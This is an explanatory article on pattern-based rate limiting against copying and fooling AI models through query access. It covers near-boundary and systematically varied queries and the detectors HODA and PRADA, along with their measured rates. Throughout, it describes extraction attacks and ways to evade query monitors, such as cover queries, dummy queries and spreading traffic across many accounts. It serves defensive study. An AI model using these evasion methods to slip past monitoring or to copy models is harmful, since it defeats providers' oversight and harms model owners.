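# Pattern-based rate limiting for AI models, and whether to target near-boundary and synthetic inputs

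## Background: query access, model copying and rate limits

Pattern-based rate limiting lets the provider of an AI model control how fast each user may query it. Unlike an ordinary rate limit, which only counts queries, a pattern-based limit also depends on what the queries contain and how they relate to one another. It slows users whose queries resemble those of someone copying the model or probing it for errors. The method relies on the empirical claim that people who attack a model through its public interface tend to send different inputs from ordinary users. Much of the early evidence concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. The issue became pressing for companies that sell access to large language models in 2026, after Anthropic and Google reported campaigns to copy their models.

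### What a provider exposes

A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the model on its own servers. Customers send inputs through an interface and get answers back, and each such request is called a query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical arrangement, in which customers pay per query and see only inputs and outputs, never the model's parameters (the numbers fixed in training). The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this query access and lists it among an attacker's capabilities. It is the easiest of them to acquire, since any customer has it.

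Services differ in how much information they return. Some classifiers return only a label, such as "spam". Others add a confidence value, the probability that the model assigns to a class. A language model returns text.

Take a lender that scores loan applications with a classifier of two features, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. Suppose the model computes a score

z = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2

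and turns it into a confidence that the loan is sound, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). It approves the loan when p is above one half, which happens when z is above zero. Classifiers of this form go by the name of logistic regression and are among the most common in use.

| Income | Debt | Score z | Confidence p | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 4 | 98% | approve |
| 62 | 20 | 0.2 | 55% | approve |
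| 58 | 20 | −0.2 | 45% | decline |
| 40 | 20 | −2 | 12% | decline |

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. Here it is the straight line where z equals zero, or income = 20 + 2 × debt. Close to the line, the model gives the two classes almost equal confidence, and a small change in the input can flip the answer. With a debt of 20, for example, an income of 62 gets the loan and an income of 58 does not. Far from the line, the same change has little effect. If the applicant in the top row earned 76 instead of 80, the confidence would fall from 98% to 97%. In a model with hundreds of features the boundary is a surface instead of a line, and in a neural network it is curved, but confidence still roughly increases with distance from the boundary.

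### Copying a model, and fooling it

Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or of part of what it can do, from its answers to queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a logistic regression with d features can be copied with d + 1 queries if the service returns precise confidence values. The loan model has two features, so three queries are enough. Anyone can invert the formula for p to get z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the model's unknown parameters. An applicant with no income and no debt gets a confidence of 0.119, so z = −2, which is the constant. An applicant with an income of 10 and no debt gets 0.269, so z = −1 and each unit of income adds 0.1. An applicant with no income and a debt of 10 gets 0.018, so z = −4 and each unit of debt subtracts 0.2.

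Nobody with those finances is likely to apply for a loan, and a provider might notice such queries. But three real applicants would do just as well, provided they do not lie on one straight line. An attack this short leaves a limiter of any kind almost nothing to act on. Limits start to matter when the model is more complicated or its answers carry less information, because the attacker then needs many more queries. Tramèr and colleagues put numbers on this:

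- They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs by a sequence of tests, on a public set of German credit records and hosted it on the commercial service BigML. From a second account they recovered every path of the tree with 1,150 queries, in about ten minutes.
- For two-class logistic regressions they needed 41 queries on average with confidence values. With labels only, a method that searches for points on the boundary needed about 2,050.
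- For small neural networks that returned labels only, they spent 108,200 queries per model on average to get copies that agreed with the originals on about 99% of test inputs.

The most direct benefit of copying a model is free use of something its owner charges for. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that a copy can leak information about the private records in the training data, and that an attacker can practise on it before trying to get past a spam or fraud filter.

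Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is the form of copying that matters most for language models. Much of it is legitimate, as when a company distils its own large model into a smaller and cheaper one. Distillation without the owner's permission is model extraction. The copier collects answers to many prompts and trains a model to imitate them. This does not recover the original's parameters, but it can carry over a valuable skill such as writing code. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese laboratories of gathering more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, said that distillation greatly shortens development times and lowers training costs.

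In a black-box evasion attack, the attacker uses queries to search for a slightly changed input that the classifier gets wrong, rather than to copy the model. "Black-box" means that the attacker has little or no inside knowledge of the model and works through the interface that every customer uses. For example, the applicant with an income of 58 and a debt of 20 could move 2 of that debt into a relative's name. The model would then approve the loan with 55% confidence, although the household is no better able to repay it. Similarly, an attacker could search for a small change that gets a malicious file past a malware filter.

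An attacker can also copy a model in order to evade it. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Nicolas Papernot and others, who first extracted a substitute that matched the original neural network on only about 80% of inputs. They then used the substitute to prepare misleading inputs, which with high probability fooled the original too. A provider that sees someone mapping its model's decision boundary therefore cannot tell from the queries alone whether that person wants to copy the model or evade it.

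### Counting queries: the token bucket

A volume-based rate limit caps how many queries an account may send in a period, whatever they contain. A common mechanism is the token bucket. Each account has a balance that refills at a fixed rate r up to a maximum C, and every query takes one unit out. When the balance is empty, the service refuses or delays further queries until it has refilled. Over a period of length t the account can send at most C + r × t queries. With a maximum of 60 and a refill of one per second, a user can send 60 queries at once and one per second after that, or 3,660 in the first hour. (The "tokens" in the bucket are units of permission. They have nothing to do with the word fragments, also called tokens, that language models read and write.)

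Anthropic's customer documentation, *Rate limits*, describes a limit of this type. It applies to a whole customer organisation and counts requests per minute as well as input and output tokens (word fragments). New organisations may start with lower limits, and a separate rule restricts how sharply usage can rise. All of these limits depend on volume or account history, not on what the customer asks.

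On the highest standard tier, an organisation may send up to 13,000 requests a minute to the newest models, or 18.7 million a day. Other caps will often limit usage first. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a ceiling of 2 million output tokens a minute on that tier, so a customer whose answers average 1,000 tokens can get 2,000 answers a minute, or 2.9 million a day, until it reaches the tier's monthly spending cap of $200,000. A firm that runs a popular support chatbot can reach such numbers without any bad intent.

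Attackers can keep each account's volume small by spreading queries across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported came through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account over the whole campaign. A customer on the highest tier is allowed to send that many in about three seconds. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated the same tactic in logs of real chatbot use. Fifty colluding accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or around 33 each, the same as a typical user. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught the simulated copying in at most 1% of weeks.

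So a cap low enough to catch the attackers would also cut off the large customers, whose volumes are much higher. Volume limits are bad at distinguishing attackers from other users, but they do make an attack more expensive. If an attacker wants a million answers within 30 days and each account may send 100 queries a day, the attacker needs 334 accounts, and each one costs something to open and maintain. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching some signs of volume, such as new accounts that go straight to maximum usage.

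### Limits that depend on the pattern

A pattern-based rate limit is one whose strictness depends on the content of an account's queries and on how they relate to one another. It can use the same bucket as before. The difference is that the refill rate falls, or the price of a query rises, as the account's traffic comes to look more like an attack. Three kinds of input are the usual grounds for suspicion:

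- Near-boundary queries lie close to a decision boundary, like an application with an income of 60 and a debt of 20, and they interest an attacker because they show where the boundary runs.
- Systematically varied queries form a series in which each input is a deliberate small change to an earlier one, like one application sent forty times with the debt lowered a little each time.
- Off-distribution queries are unlikely under the distribution of inputs that the service normally receives, like the applicant with no income and no debt, and they often turn out to be synthetic, meaning that a program or a model made them and no real use gave rise to them.

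Synthetic inputs aren't always off-distribution, because a script can invent applicants who look entirely normal. Real applicants can also be off-distribution if their finances are very odd.

Little of this is visible in a single query, and the evidence, if there is any, is in the queries taken together. Many honest borrowers are near the boundary, and some of them will correct a figure and apply again. Single queries are even more ambiguous with language models. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) explain in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that people who copy these models often take their prompts from natural text, ordinary task inputs or templates in a subject such as medicine, so each prompt looks harmless.

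### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a detector separates attacks from ordinary traffic, meaning queries from users who are not attacking the model. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary users, requests or time windows that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flagged everybody would have a perfect detection rate. Most detectors flag whatever scores above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

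Liu and colleagues' detector takes a window of 1,500 queries, converts each query into a vector that represents its meaning, and measures how far the whole set lies from past ordinary traffic. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows and every window made up entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7% of windows in which a tenth of the queries were attacks, but only 59% when the share was a twentieth (75 of 1,500). Detection rates therefore depend on the share of attack queries in the window, and a rate measured on pure attack traffic is a poor guide to performance on mixed traffic.

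False-alarm rates also transfer poorly to new traffic. Khilar ran the same kind of test on weekly populations of real chatbot users, with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, and got them in 11.6%, probably because ordinary traffic changes. Liu and colleagues drew their ordinary test windows from the same collections of text as their calibration queries, whereas Khilar tested on later weeks, when people were asking about other things. Another of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarm in 960 windows, but this only shows that the rate is below about 12%, because the windows came from only 24 different weeks and windows from the same week share the same events and fashions. With 960 independent windows, the upper bound would have been about 0.3%.

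Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged users are innocent, because attackers are rare. If 100 of a service's 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, a detector that flags 90% of attackers' accounts and 1% of ordinary users' accounts would flag 90 attackers and 999 ordinary users. About 92% of the accounts that a limiter then slowed would belong to people doing nothing wrong.

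## Queries close to a decision boundary

The loan applicant with an income of 62 and a debt of 20 is near the decision boundary, because slightly worse finances would turn the approval into a refusal. A limiter has to quantify this closeness. Two measures are common, and the same query can be near the boundary by one and far from it by the other.

### Distance and confidence gap

One measure of closeness is how far an input has to move before its label changes. For this applicant, the nearest point on the boundary has an income of 61.6 and a debt of 20.8, so the distance is √(0.4² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.9, or about $900. The other measure is the gap between the model's two highest confidences. The model gives this applicant 55% for "sound" and 45% for "unsound", a gap of 10 percentage points. An applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 10 is far from the boundary by both measures, with a distance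 of 17.9 and a gap of 96 points.

In a logistic regression, distance from the boundary and confidence both grow with the size of the score z, so they rank inputs in the same order. Even there, a cut-off on one doesn't correspond to a fixed cut-off on the other. Suppose the lender multiplied every number in its formula by ten. The boundary would stay where it is and the applicant would still be $900 from it, but the confidence would rise from 55% to 88% and the gap from 10 points to 76.

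Confidence and distance from the boundary agree even less in decision trees. A tree divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same confidence. If 52% of past borrowers in a leaf repaid, every applicant in that leaf gets a confidence of 52%, including those far from its edge. In a neighbouring leaf where 97% repaid, an applicant one dollar from the edge gets 97%.

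The disagreement is most serious in deep neural networks. With an ordinary image classifier, a change too small for a person to notice can flip the label of almost any photograph, because tiny changes to many numbers add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and if a barely visible change to each one moves the score by 0.01 in the same direction, the total moves by about 31. The changes have to be chosen for this effect, since random changes of the same size rarely flip the label. But nearly every photograph is close to a boundary by the distance measure, including those that the network labels with 99% confidence, so a limiter that used this measure to decide which users to slow would slow everybody.

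The gap also takes much less computation. The provider gets it with every answer, even if the customer sees only the label, whereas finding the nearest input with another label requires a search for each query. So the gap or something like it is the practical choice for neural networks.

### What a boundary query is worth

The simplest case is a model with one input between 0 and 1 that approves everything above a secret threshold. Someone who wants to find the threshold can ask about the midpoint, see which half it must be in, and ask about the midpoint of that half. With a threshold of 0.3, the search begins like this:

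| Query | Input | Answer | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | approve | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | decline | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | approve | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | approve | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | decline | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |

Each answer halves the interval, so n queries leave a width of 1/2ⁿ. After 20 queries that is 1/1,048,576, or about one millionth.

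Random queries are far less efficient. If N inputs fall at random between 0 and 1, the nearest one on each side of the threshold is on average about 1/(N + 1) away, so the threshold is known to lie within an interval of about 2/(N + 1). Narrowing that interval to the same one millionth takes about 2.1 million queries. Under a limit of one query per second, the random search would take 24 days, compared with 20 seconds for the search that uses chosen queries.

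The chosen queries are also easy to recognise. Query k is at most 1/2ᵏ from the threshold, so at least 14 of the 20 are within 1/128 of it. Only about 1.6% of random queries would be that close.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) links this to active learning, an established branch of learning theory in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled rather than taking whatever it is given. A copier does the same, using the provider's model as the source of labels, so any active-learning algorithm that is allowed to invent its own inputs also works as an extraction attack with the same number of queries.

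For a linear classifier with d features, they cite these results. Let ε be the share of inputs on which the copy may disagree with the original. Random queries then need a number of the order d/ε, and chosen queries a number of the order d × log(1/ε), provided that the inputs follow a reasonably regular distribution such as a bell curve. With 64 features, and leaving out constants and smaller factors, the formulas give:

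| Permitted disagreement ε | Chosen queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 425 | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 638 | 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 850 | 640,000 |

Each tenfold gain in accuracy takes about 210 more queries if the copier chooses them, but ten times as many if they are random. If a provider could force copiers to use random queries, it would therefore make precise copies much harder to produce but barely hinder rough ones.

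Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a 64-feature classifier of handwritten digits that returned only labels. After 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices, the copy's coefficients were within 0.0001 of the original's, with both sets scaled to length one. They also measured where two algorithms for this kind of attack sent their queries, and most were very close to the boundary. In another test, they sent uniformly random inputs to a model whose answers were deliberately unreliable near the boundary. That attack needed up to 10,000 queries for an error of about 0.1 and about 10 million for 0.001.

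An older method by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek changes one feature at a time until the label flips, then calculates the model's coefficients from the points where it flipped. On a set of breast cancer records, it took more than 900 queries, while the newer algorithm took 400. Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly trained a copy and queried the original at the points where the copy was least certain. They needed 827 queries on average to make a copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs, while Lowd and Meek's method needed roughly 2,050 on the same models.

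In this last approach, the attacker picks points near the copy's boundary. Early on the copy may be badly wrong, so those points need not be near the real model's boundary, and a detector that looks for queries near the real boundary could miss them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues refined the idea for classifiers with curved boundaries by drawing random points and sending only the one for which the current copy's prediction was least certain. They copied four models with between 48 and 1,001 queries each, at 94% to 98% accuracy. A detector that needs a few hundred queries to flag an attack would be too late for the quickest of these.

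Choosing queries doesn't always reduce the number needed. Suppose a model returns yes only on one interval of length 0.001 somewhere between 0 and 1. Until a query lands in that interval, every answer is no and a binary search can't begin. Even the best-planned search may need about a thousand queries to get its first yes, roughly as many as a random search needs on average. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that for some kinds of model, active learning needs as many queries as passive learning.

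### Copying from a distance

All of these advantages depend on the service returning only a label. When it returns exact confidences, inputs near the boundary may be no more useful than others. Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression by solving equations, which an attacker can do with almost any d + 1 inputs.

Three unremarkable loan applicants are enough:

| Income | Debt | Confidence | Score z | Distance from boundary |
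|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 98.20% | 4 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.75% | 6 | 26.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 11.92% | −2 | 8.9 |

Solving the three equations recovers the lender's formula, and with it the whole boundary. But the smallest confidence gap among the three queries was 76 points, so no detector of near-boundary queries could flag any of them.

The attack depends on precise answers. If the service rounded its confidences to whole percentages, the second applicant would get 100%, which doesn't correspond to any finite score. A rounding error of half a percentage point shifts the recovered score by 0.02 when the confidence is 50%, but by about 0.25 when it is 98%. Rounding therefore makes distant queries less informative and gives the attacker a reason to return to querying near the boundary, where a detector might be monitoring.

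The same method works on larger models, but it needs more equations. Tramèr and colleagues copied a five-class regression with 530 unknown parameters perfectly with 530 queries. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries to reach over 99.9% agreement. None of these queries depended on an earlier answer, so the attacker could send them all in one batch, before a limiter that reacts to developing patterns could detect one.

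Querying near the boundary can be a poor way to copy a large image network. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021) ran several attacks on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The network was 94.4% accurate. One attack started from a few hundred genuine images and altered them in directions meant to change the label. After 50,000 queries, each returning the network's confidence in every class, its copy was 41% accurate. Another attack sent 50,000 unaltered photographs from a related collection and produced a copy that was 80% accurate. The altered images were many small variations on a few originals, so the copy presumably learned much less from them about the variety of real photographs.

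The theory gives a good reason to monitor queries near the decision boundary when a model is simple and returns only labels. The link between copying a model and querying near its boundary weakens as answers become more detailed and models get larger.

### A margin around the boundary

The earliest detectors of boundary queries come from digital watermarking, which hides a pattern in an image or recording to prove where it came from. A program that checks for the watermark outputs yes or no, so it has a decision boundary like any classifier. A pirate can keep altering a marked image and checking it until the program no longer detects the watermark. Watermarking researchers noticed that this search concentrates queries near the boundary, and they began to count those within a narrow margin on either side.

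Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018), in *Forgotten Siblings*, moved the idea to decision trees. They wanted to stop the attack by Tramèr and colleagues that recovers a tree's paths, which finds the edges of each leaf by repeated halving. Their detector works as follows:

1. It draws a margin just inside the edges of every leaf. The width depends on the training data. As Quiring, Arp and Rieck explain in *Fraternal Twins* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, the margin is narrow where many training examples lie close to an edge and wide where there are few. This protects some of the honest users who happen to be near a boundary.
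2. For each leaf, it keeps track of the share of queries that fall in the margin.
3. It averages these shares over all leaves and raises the alarm if the average exceeds 0.3.

The detector was tested on five public data sets. Half of each was used to build the tree and set the margins, and the other half simulated an honest user's queries. The honest user's average never rose above 0.2. Without a defence, the attack recovered every tree in full. When the detector blocked the attacker at the alarm, the attack had recovered at most a fifth of the leaves. When the service instead began to give random answers, the attack was still searching after a million queries for boundaries that didn't exist.

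Quiring and colleagues then gave the attacker 40 cover queries for each real one, to bring the average down. The cover queries had random values in one version and came from leaked training data in another. The last four columns show how much of the tree the attacker recovered.

| Data set | Leaves | Queries needed without defence | Plain attack | Random cover | Cover from 10% of training data | Cover from 50% of training data |
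|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5 | 108 | 9% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13 | 871 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
| College | 19 | 2,216 | 10% | 8% | 29% | 100% |
| Orange Juice | 59 | 4,804 | 20% | 48% | 46% | 100% |
| Wine Quality | 89 | 9,615 | 11% | 11% | 43% | 100% |

Random cover defeated the detector completely only on the smallest tree. On the others it took many queries and worked only partly. With the Orange Juice data, the attacker used 86,354 queries to extract less than half of a tree that took 4,804 queries to extract without the defense. Because of the averaging over leaves, cover queries help only in the leaves where they land, and an attacker who doesn't know the tree can't spread them evenly. Realistic inputs spread across the leaves without that knowledge, which is why the attacker who held half of the training data recovered everything.

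The threshold also limits how many extra queries the detector can force on a well-informed attacker. Since it tolerates three margin queries in ten, an attacker who places cover queries perfectly would need only about 3.3 times as many queries in total. That increase is still useful to a rate limiter, which aims to make attacks slower and more expensive, but it is far smaller than the factor of 100,000 between chosen and random queries in the threshold example.

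The evidence on false alarms is thin. None of the 25 simulated honest users (five repetitions on each of five data sets) triggered an alarm, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in ten. Each of these users also sent a random sample of the same data that the margins were fitted to. A real customer, such as a broker who specialises in applicants whom other lenders have turned down, might send mostly borderline cases.

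### Hardness instead of distance

HODA, the detector that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues built, uses the history of the network's training instead of measuring distance. A network goes through its training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. The provider saves copies of the network during training, for example after epochs 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. When a query arrives, all five copies label it. The query's hardness is the position, counting from zero, of the first copy whose label agrees with all the later ones. If the labels are dog, dog, dog, dog, dog, the hardness is 0. If they are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, it is 3, because the label stays "dog" from the fourth copy onward.

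Hardness roughly tracks closeness to a decision boundary. When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 test images by how the network represents them, easy images fell inside each class's cluster and hard ones mostly at the borders. With 100 saved copies, the network correctly classified more than 99% of images with a hardness below 30 and fewer than 55% of those at 90 or above.

A single hard image isn't evidence of an attack, so HODA counts how many of each user's queries fall at each level of hardness. After 100 queries, it compares this histogram with the normal one, measuring distance as one minus their correlation. The alarm threshold is the largest distance found among 40,000 random batches of normal images, so setting it requires no examples of attacks. HODA stores only five or eleven whole numbers per user and no queries, but it has to run each query through five or eleven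 networks instead of one.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 ordinary users and 10,000 attackers for each of four attacks. Two attacks used altered images, and two used unaltered photographs from related collections. With eleven saved copies and 100 queries per user, HODA detected every attacker and flagged 0.02% of ordinary users. PRADA, an earlier detector that compares distances between a user's own queries, detected fewer than 5% of the photograph attacks on the CIFAR-10 network even after 500 queries. An attacker cut off after sending 100 photographs to that network would have had a copy with about 17% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

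It is less clear that HODA works because attackers go near the boundary. The photograph attacks don't search for the boundary. Their images are hard because they show things the network never learned to sort. Similarly, CIFAR-10's own test images are hard for a network trained on a different set of classes, though most of them are easy for one trained on CIFAR-10. On the other hand, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that photographs with tiny changes designed to fool the network have very different hardness histograms from normal photographs, although the distance between the two sets is very small. Hardness evidently reflects both closeness to the boundary and unfamiliarity, and it picks up differences that plain distance misses.

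This mixture can also cause false alarms when honest users' inputs are slightly unfamiliar. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated honest users who sent images from STL-10, a collection showing the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. HODA flagged 5.27% of these users, more than 250 times the rate for users who sent CIFAR-10 images. They report that a higher threshold brings this rate close to zero with almost no loss of detection, but a provider would need to know about such users beforehand to choose that threshold.

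Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely for heavy users. If a service started a new histogram every 100 queries, a customer who sent 100,000 queries would be tested 1,000 times. With a false-alarm rate of 0.02% per test, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 18%.

The attackers in these tests also had few or no genuine inputs. When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave them 1,000 normal images to mix in, longer histograms restored high detection in most cases. The exception was the photograph attacks on the CIFAR-10 network that used nine normal images for every attack image. HODA did not detect these reliably even with 4,000 queries per user, though that mixture requires ten times as many queries. An attacker could also spread the 50,000 queries over about 500 accounts, so that each account sent only about 100, the length of a single test.

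### Models that write text

None of these experiments involved a language model, and it isn't obvious what the decision boundary would be for one. A language model writes one token (word fragment) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Formally, this makes it a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, with a gap in probability between the two most likely tokens.

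But with a language model, a small gap between the top two tokens can reflect a choice between interchangeable words. Suppose a reply begins "I'm" and the model gives 31% to "glad" and 30% to "happy". By the confidence measure, this is about as close to a boundary as an input can be, but the choice hardly matters and a copier gains nothing special by finding it. A reply of several hundred tokens is likely to contain many such near-ties, whoever asked for it. Averaging the gaps over a reply would mostly measure how open-ended the task is, so people who ask for poems would look more suspicious than people who ask for arithmetic.

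Measuring a prompt's distance from the boundary works no better, because changing one word in a prompt will often change the wording of a long answer. If every different text counts as a different label, almost every prompt is one small edit from a boundary. For the measure to be useful, the provider would have to decide which answers count as the same.

The idea of a decision boundary applies again when a language model chooses from a short list of answers, such as when it passes or fails an essay or sorts emails into folders. The provider can then add up the probability of each answer and compare the top two, as with any classifier. The idea also applies to safety classifiers, which screen prompts and replies for dangerous content. When someone searches for inputs that get past them, the queries also tend to cluster near the boundary.

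Someone using distillation to copy a model's programming skill needs many good programs to train on, and a program the model wrote with complete confidence is at least as useful as one it was unsure about. A copier who wants to save queries can pick the prompts that are hardest for the copy, but those prompts are near a decision boundary only in the copier's own model, which the provider can't see.

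## Series of systematically varied queries

People who probe a classifier often send long series of systematically varied queries. A provider can look for such series by storing past queries and comparing new ones with them, even when it can't tell whether a given query is near a decision boundary. This is called stateful detection. Researchers developed the main methods between 2018 and 2023, mostly for image classifiers.

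### Why attacks produce near-copies

One reason is slope estimation. A model's slope at some input is the amount by which its confidence changes when a feature changes slightly. An attacker who knows the slopes knows which small change will do most to alter the answer. In the loan example, an applicant with an income of 58 and a debt of 20 could find them like this:

| Query | Income | Debt | Confidence | What the applicant learns |
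|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 20 | 45.0% | Starting point: declined |
| 2 | 59 | 20 | 47.5% | $1,000 more income adds 2.5 points |
| 3 | 58 | 19 | 50.0% | $1,000 less debt adds 5 points |
| 4 | 58 | 18 | 55.0% | Approved |

Reducing the debt helps twice as much as raising the income, so the applicant reduces it again and gets the loan. All four applications lie within about $2,240 of one another. By comparison, the applicant with an income of $80,000 and a debt of $10,000 is about $41,000 away from the one with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $20,000.

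A small colour image has many more features (3,072 numbers), so changing each one separately takes 3,072 queries per step. The first attack of this kind changed the pixels individually, as Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Blacklight*. Later attacks use fewer queries by changing all the pixels at once in a few random directions and combining the results.

Slopes are harder to estimate when the service returns only a label, because a small change to the input usually leaves the label the same. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an attack that samples 50 close neighbours of a point and uses the share with each label as a substitute for confidence. By default it does this at four points for every slope estimate, so a single step takes 200 queries on nearly identical images.

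Attackers also search by repeatedly halving the line between two inputs that get different answers. Suppose an applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $20,000 is declined, and one with $80,000 and $10,000 is approved. The first three queries would be $60,000 and $15,000; $50,000 and $17,500; and $55,000 and $16,250. The distance between successive queries halves each time, starting with $10,300 and then $5,150. Li and colleagues describe a label-only attack on images that alternates this search with slope estimation.

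Model extraction can produce near-copies too. In the attack by Papernot and others, the attacker labels a few genuine examples, called seeds, with the provider's model and trains a rough copy on them. A program then moves each example a small step in the direction that would most disturb the copy's answer:

new input = old input + η × sign(slope)

The sign is +1 or −1, so every feature moves by exactly η. The attacker sends the new inputs to the provider's model, adds the answers to the training set and repeats. The set doubles each round, so 100 seeds become 102,400 examples after ten rounds.

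These steps can lead back to inputs already queried. With η set to $2,000, the declined applicant at 58 and 20 becomes 60 and 18, whom the model approves. The next step, meant to reverse that approval, leads back to 58 and 20. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) observed similar overlaps in a small simulation. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the copy's agreement with the original on random inputs stopped rising after 6,400 queries, which they attributed to this effect.

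### Testing the distances between queries

PRADA, Juuti and colleagues' detector, looks for unnatural regularity in these distances. The distance between two random points in a bounded space roughly follows a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between honest users' queries to do the same. A program that changes its queries in fixed steps keeps producing the same distance. On images of 28 by 28 pixels, a step that moves every pixel by η covers a distance of η × √784, or 28η, whatever the image shows. When many queries are one step from an earlier one, the distribution of distances has a spike at that value.

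The detector handles each user's queries as follows:

1. The model classifies the new query. PRADA measures the distance to every stored query from the same user in the same class, and records the smallest.
2. It stores the query only if this smallest distance is above a threshold, which is the mean of such distances within the stored set minus one standard deviation. The threshold can rise but not fall. Near-copies therefore leave a distance on record without filling up the storage.
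3. Once it has more than 100 distances, it leaves out any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check of whether numbers follow a bell curve.
4. It raises the alarm if the test statistic W is below a chosen threshold δ.

The statistic is W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)². Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the constants aᵢ come from the typical values of a sorted sample from a bell curve. W is close to 1 when the distances fit the curve and lower when they don't.

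Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for German road signs in 43 classes. They ran four extraction attacks. One is a line search by Tramèr and colleagues, which starts with 5,000 random images. The other three grow a training set from seeds: Papernot's method, a variant that steps towards randomly chosen classes, and a variant that shifts the colours. The table shows how many queries each attacker had sent when PRADA flagged the attack.

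| Model and threshold δ | False alarms | Line search | Papernot's steps | Random-class steps | Colour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not tested |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Road signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Road signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Road signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, without photo sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

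The seed-based attacks began with 100 genuine digits or 430 genuine road signs, and on digits PRADA detected them within 20 to 40 queries of the first artificial image. The line search took longer to detect because its first 5,000 images, which were random, did not trigger an alarm. It also copied a deep network poorly. After 102,400 queries, its copy of the digit classifier scored only 6.3% for agreement with the original.

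PRADA missed the random-class attack on road signs at the two lower thresholds because the attack's steps were unusually large, and the resulting distances happened to match the spread among genuine road-sign images. Raising δ to 0.94 caught the attack but also caused many false alarms in a simulation of honest users with a natural reason to send similar images. Juuti and colleagues had simulated a car approaching road signs with 207 sequences of 30 photographs, each sequence showing one sign as the car gets closer. Distances between images are small within a sequence and large between sequences, so they don't follow a bell curve. The 0.1% in the table excludes this traffic.

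The false-alarm figures are rates per window of 50 queries, averaged over all the honest traffic that Juuti and colleagues simulated for each model. Across the two models, that traffic came from 30 users who each sent 6,000 randomly drawn images, plus the photo sequences except where the table leaves them out. Most of the 0.6% at 0.90 must come from the photo sequences, because without them the rate was only 0.1% even at the stricter setting of 0.94. If alarms at the 0.1% rate were independent, about one in nine of the users who sent randomly drawn images would still get at least one in their 120 windows. But alarms probably cluster in a few users, because PRADA keeps adding to the same record of distances.

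When an alarm comes after 120 queries, the attacker already has the labels of all the seeds. Papernot's method scored 40% for agreement on digits with the seeds alone and 95% after 102,400 queries. With the better training methods that Juuti and colleagues introduced, the seeds alone gave 83% and the full random-class attack gave 98%. Stopping that attack at the first alarm would have prevented relatively little of the copying, but it would have done more against evasion. Images prepared with the copy to get a particular wrong answer from the original worked 6.5% of the time when the copy was trained on the seeds, and 39% of the time after the full series.

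An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries, chosen only to make the distances look bell-shaped. Juuti and colleagues calculated how many this would take:

| Model | Attack | Useful queries | Dummy queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot's steps | 1,600 | 14,274 |
| Digits | Random-class steps | 1,600 | 4,764 |
| Digits | Line search | 10,000 | 79,980 |
| Road signs | Papernot's steps | 6,680 | 41,160 |
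| Road signs | Random-class steps | 6,680 | 19,986 |
| Road signs | Line search | 10,000 | 99,990 |
| Road signs | Colour shifts | 6,680 | 39,972 |

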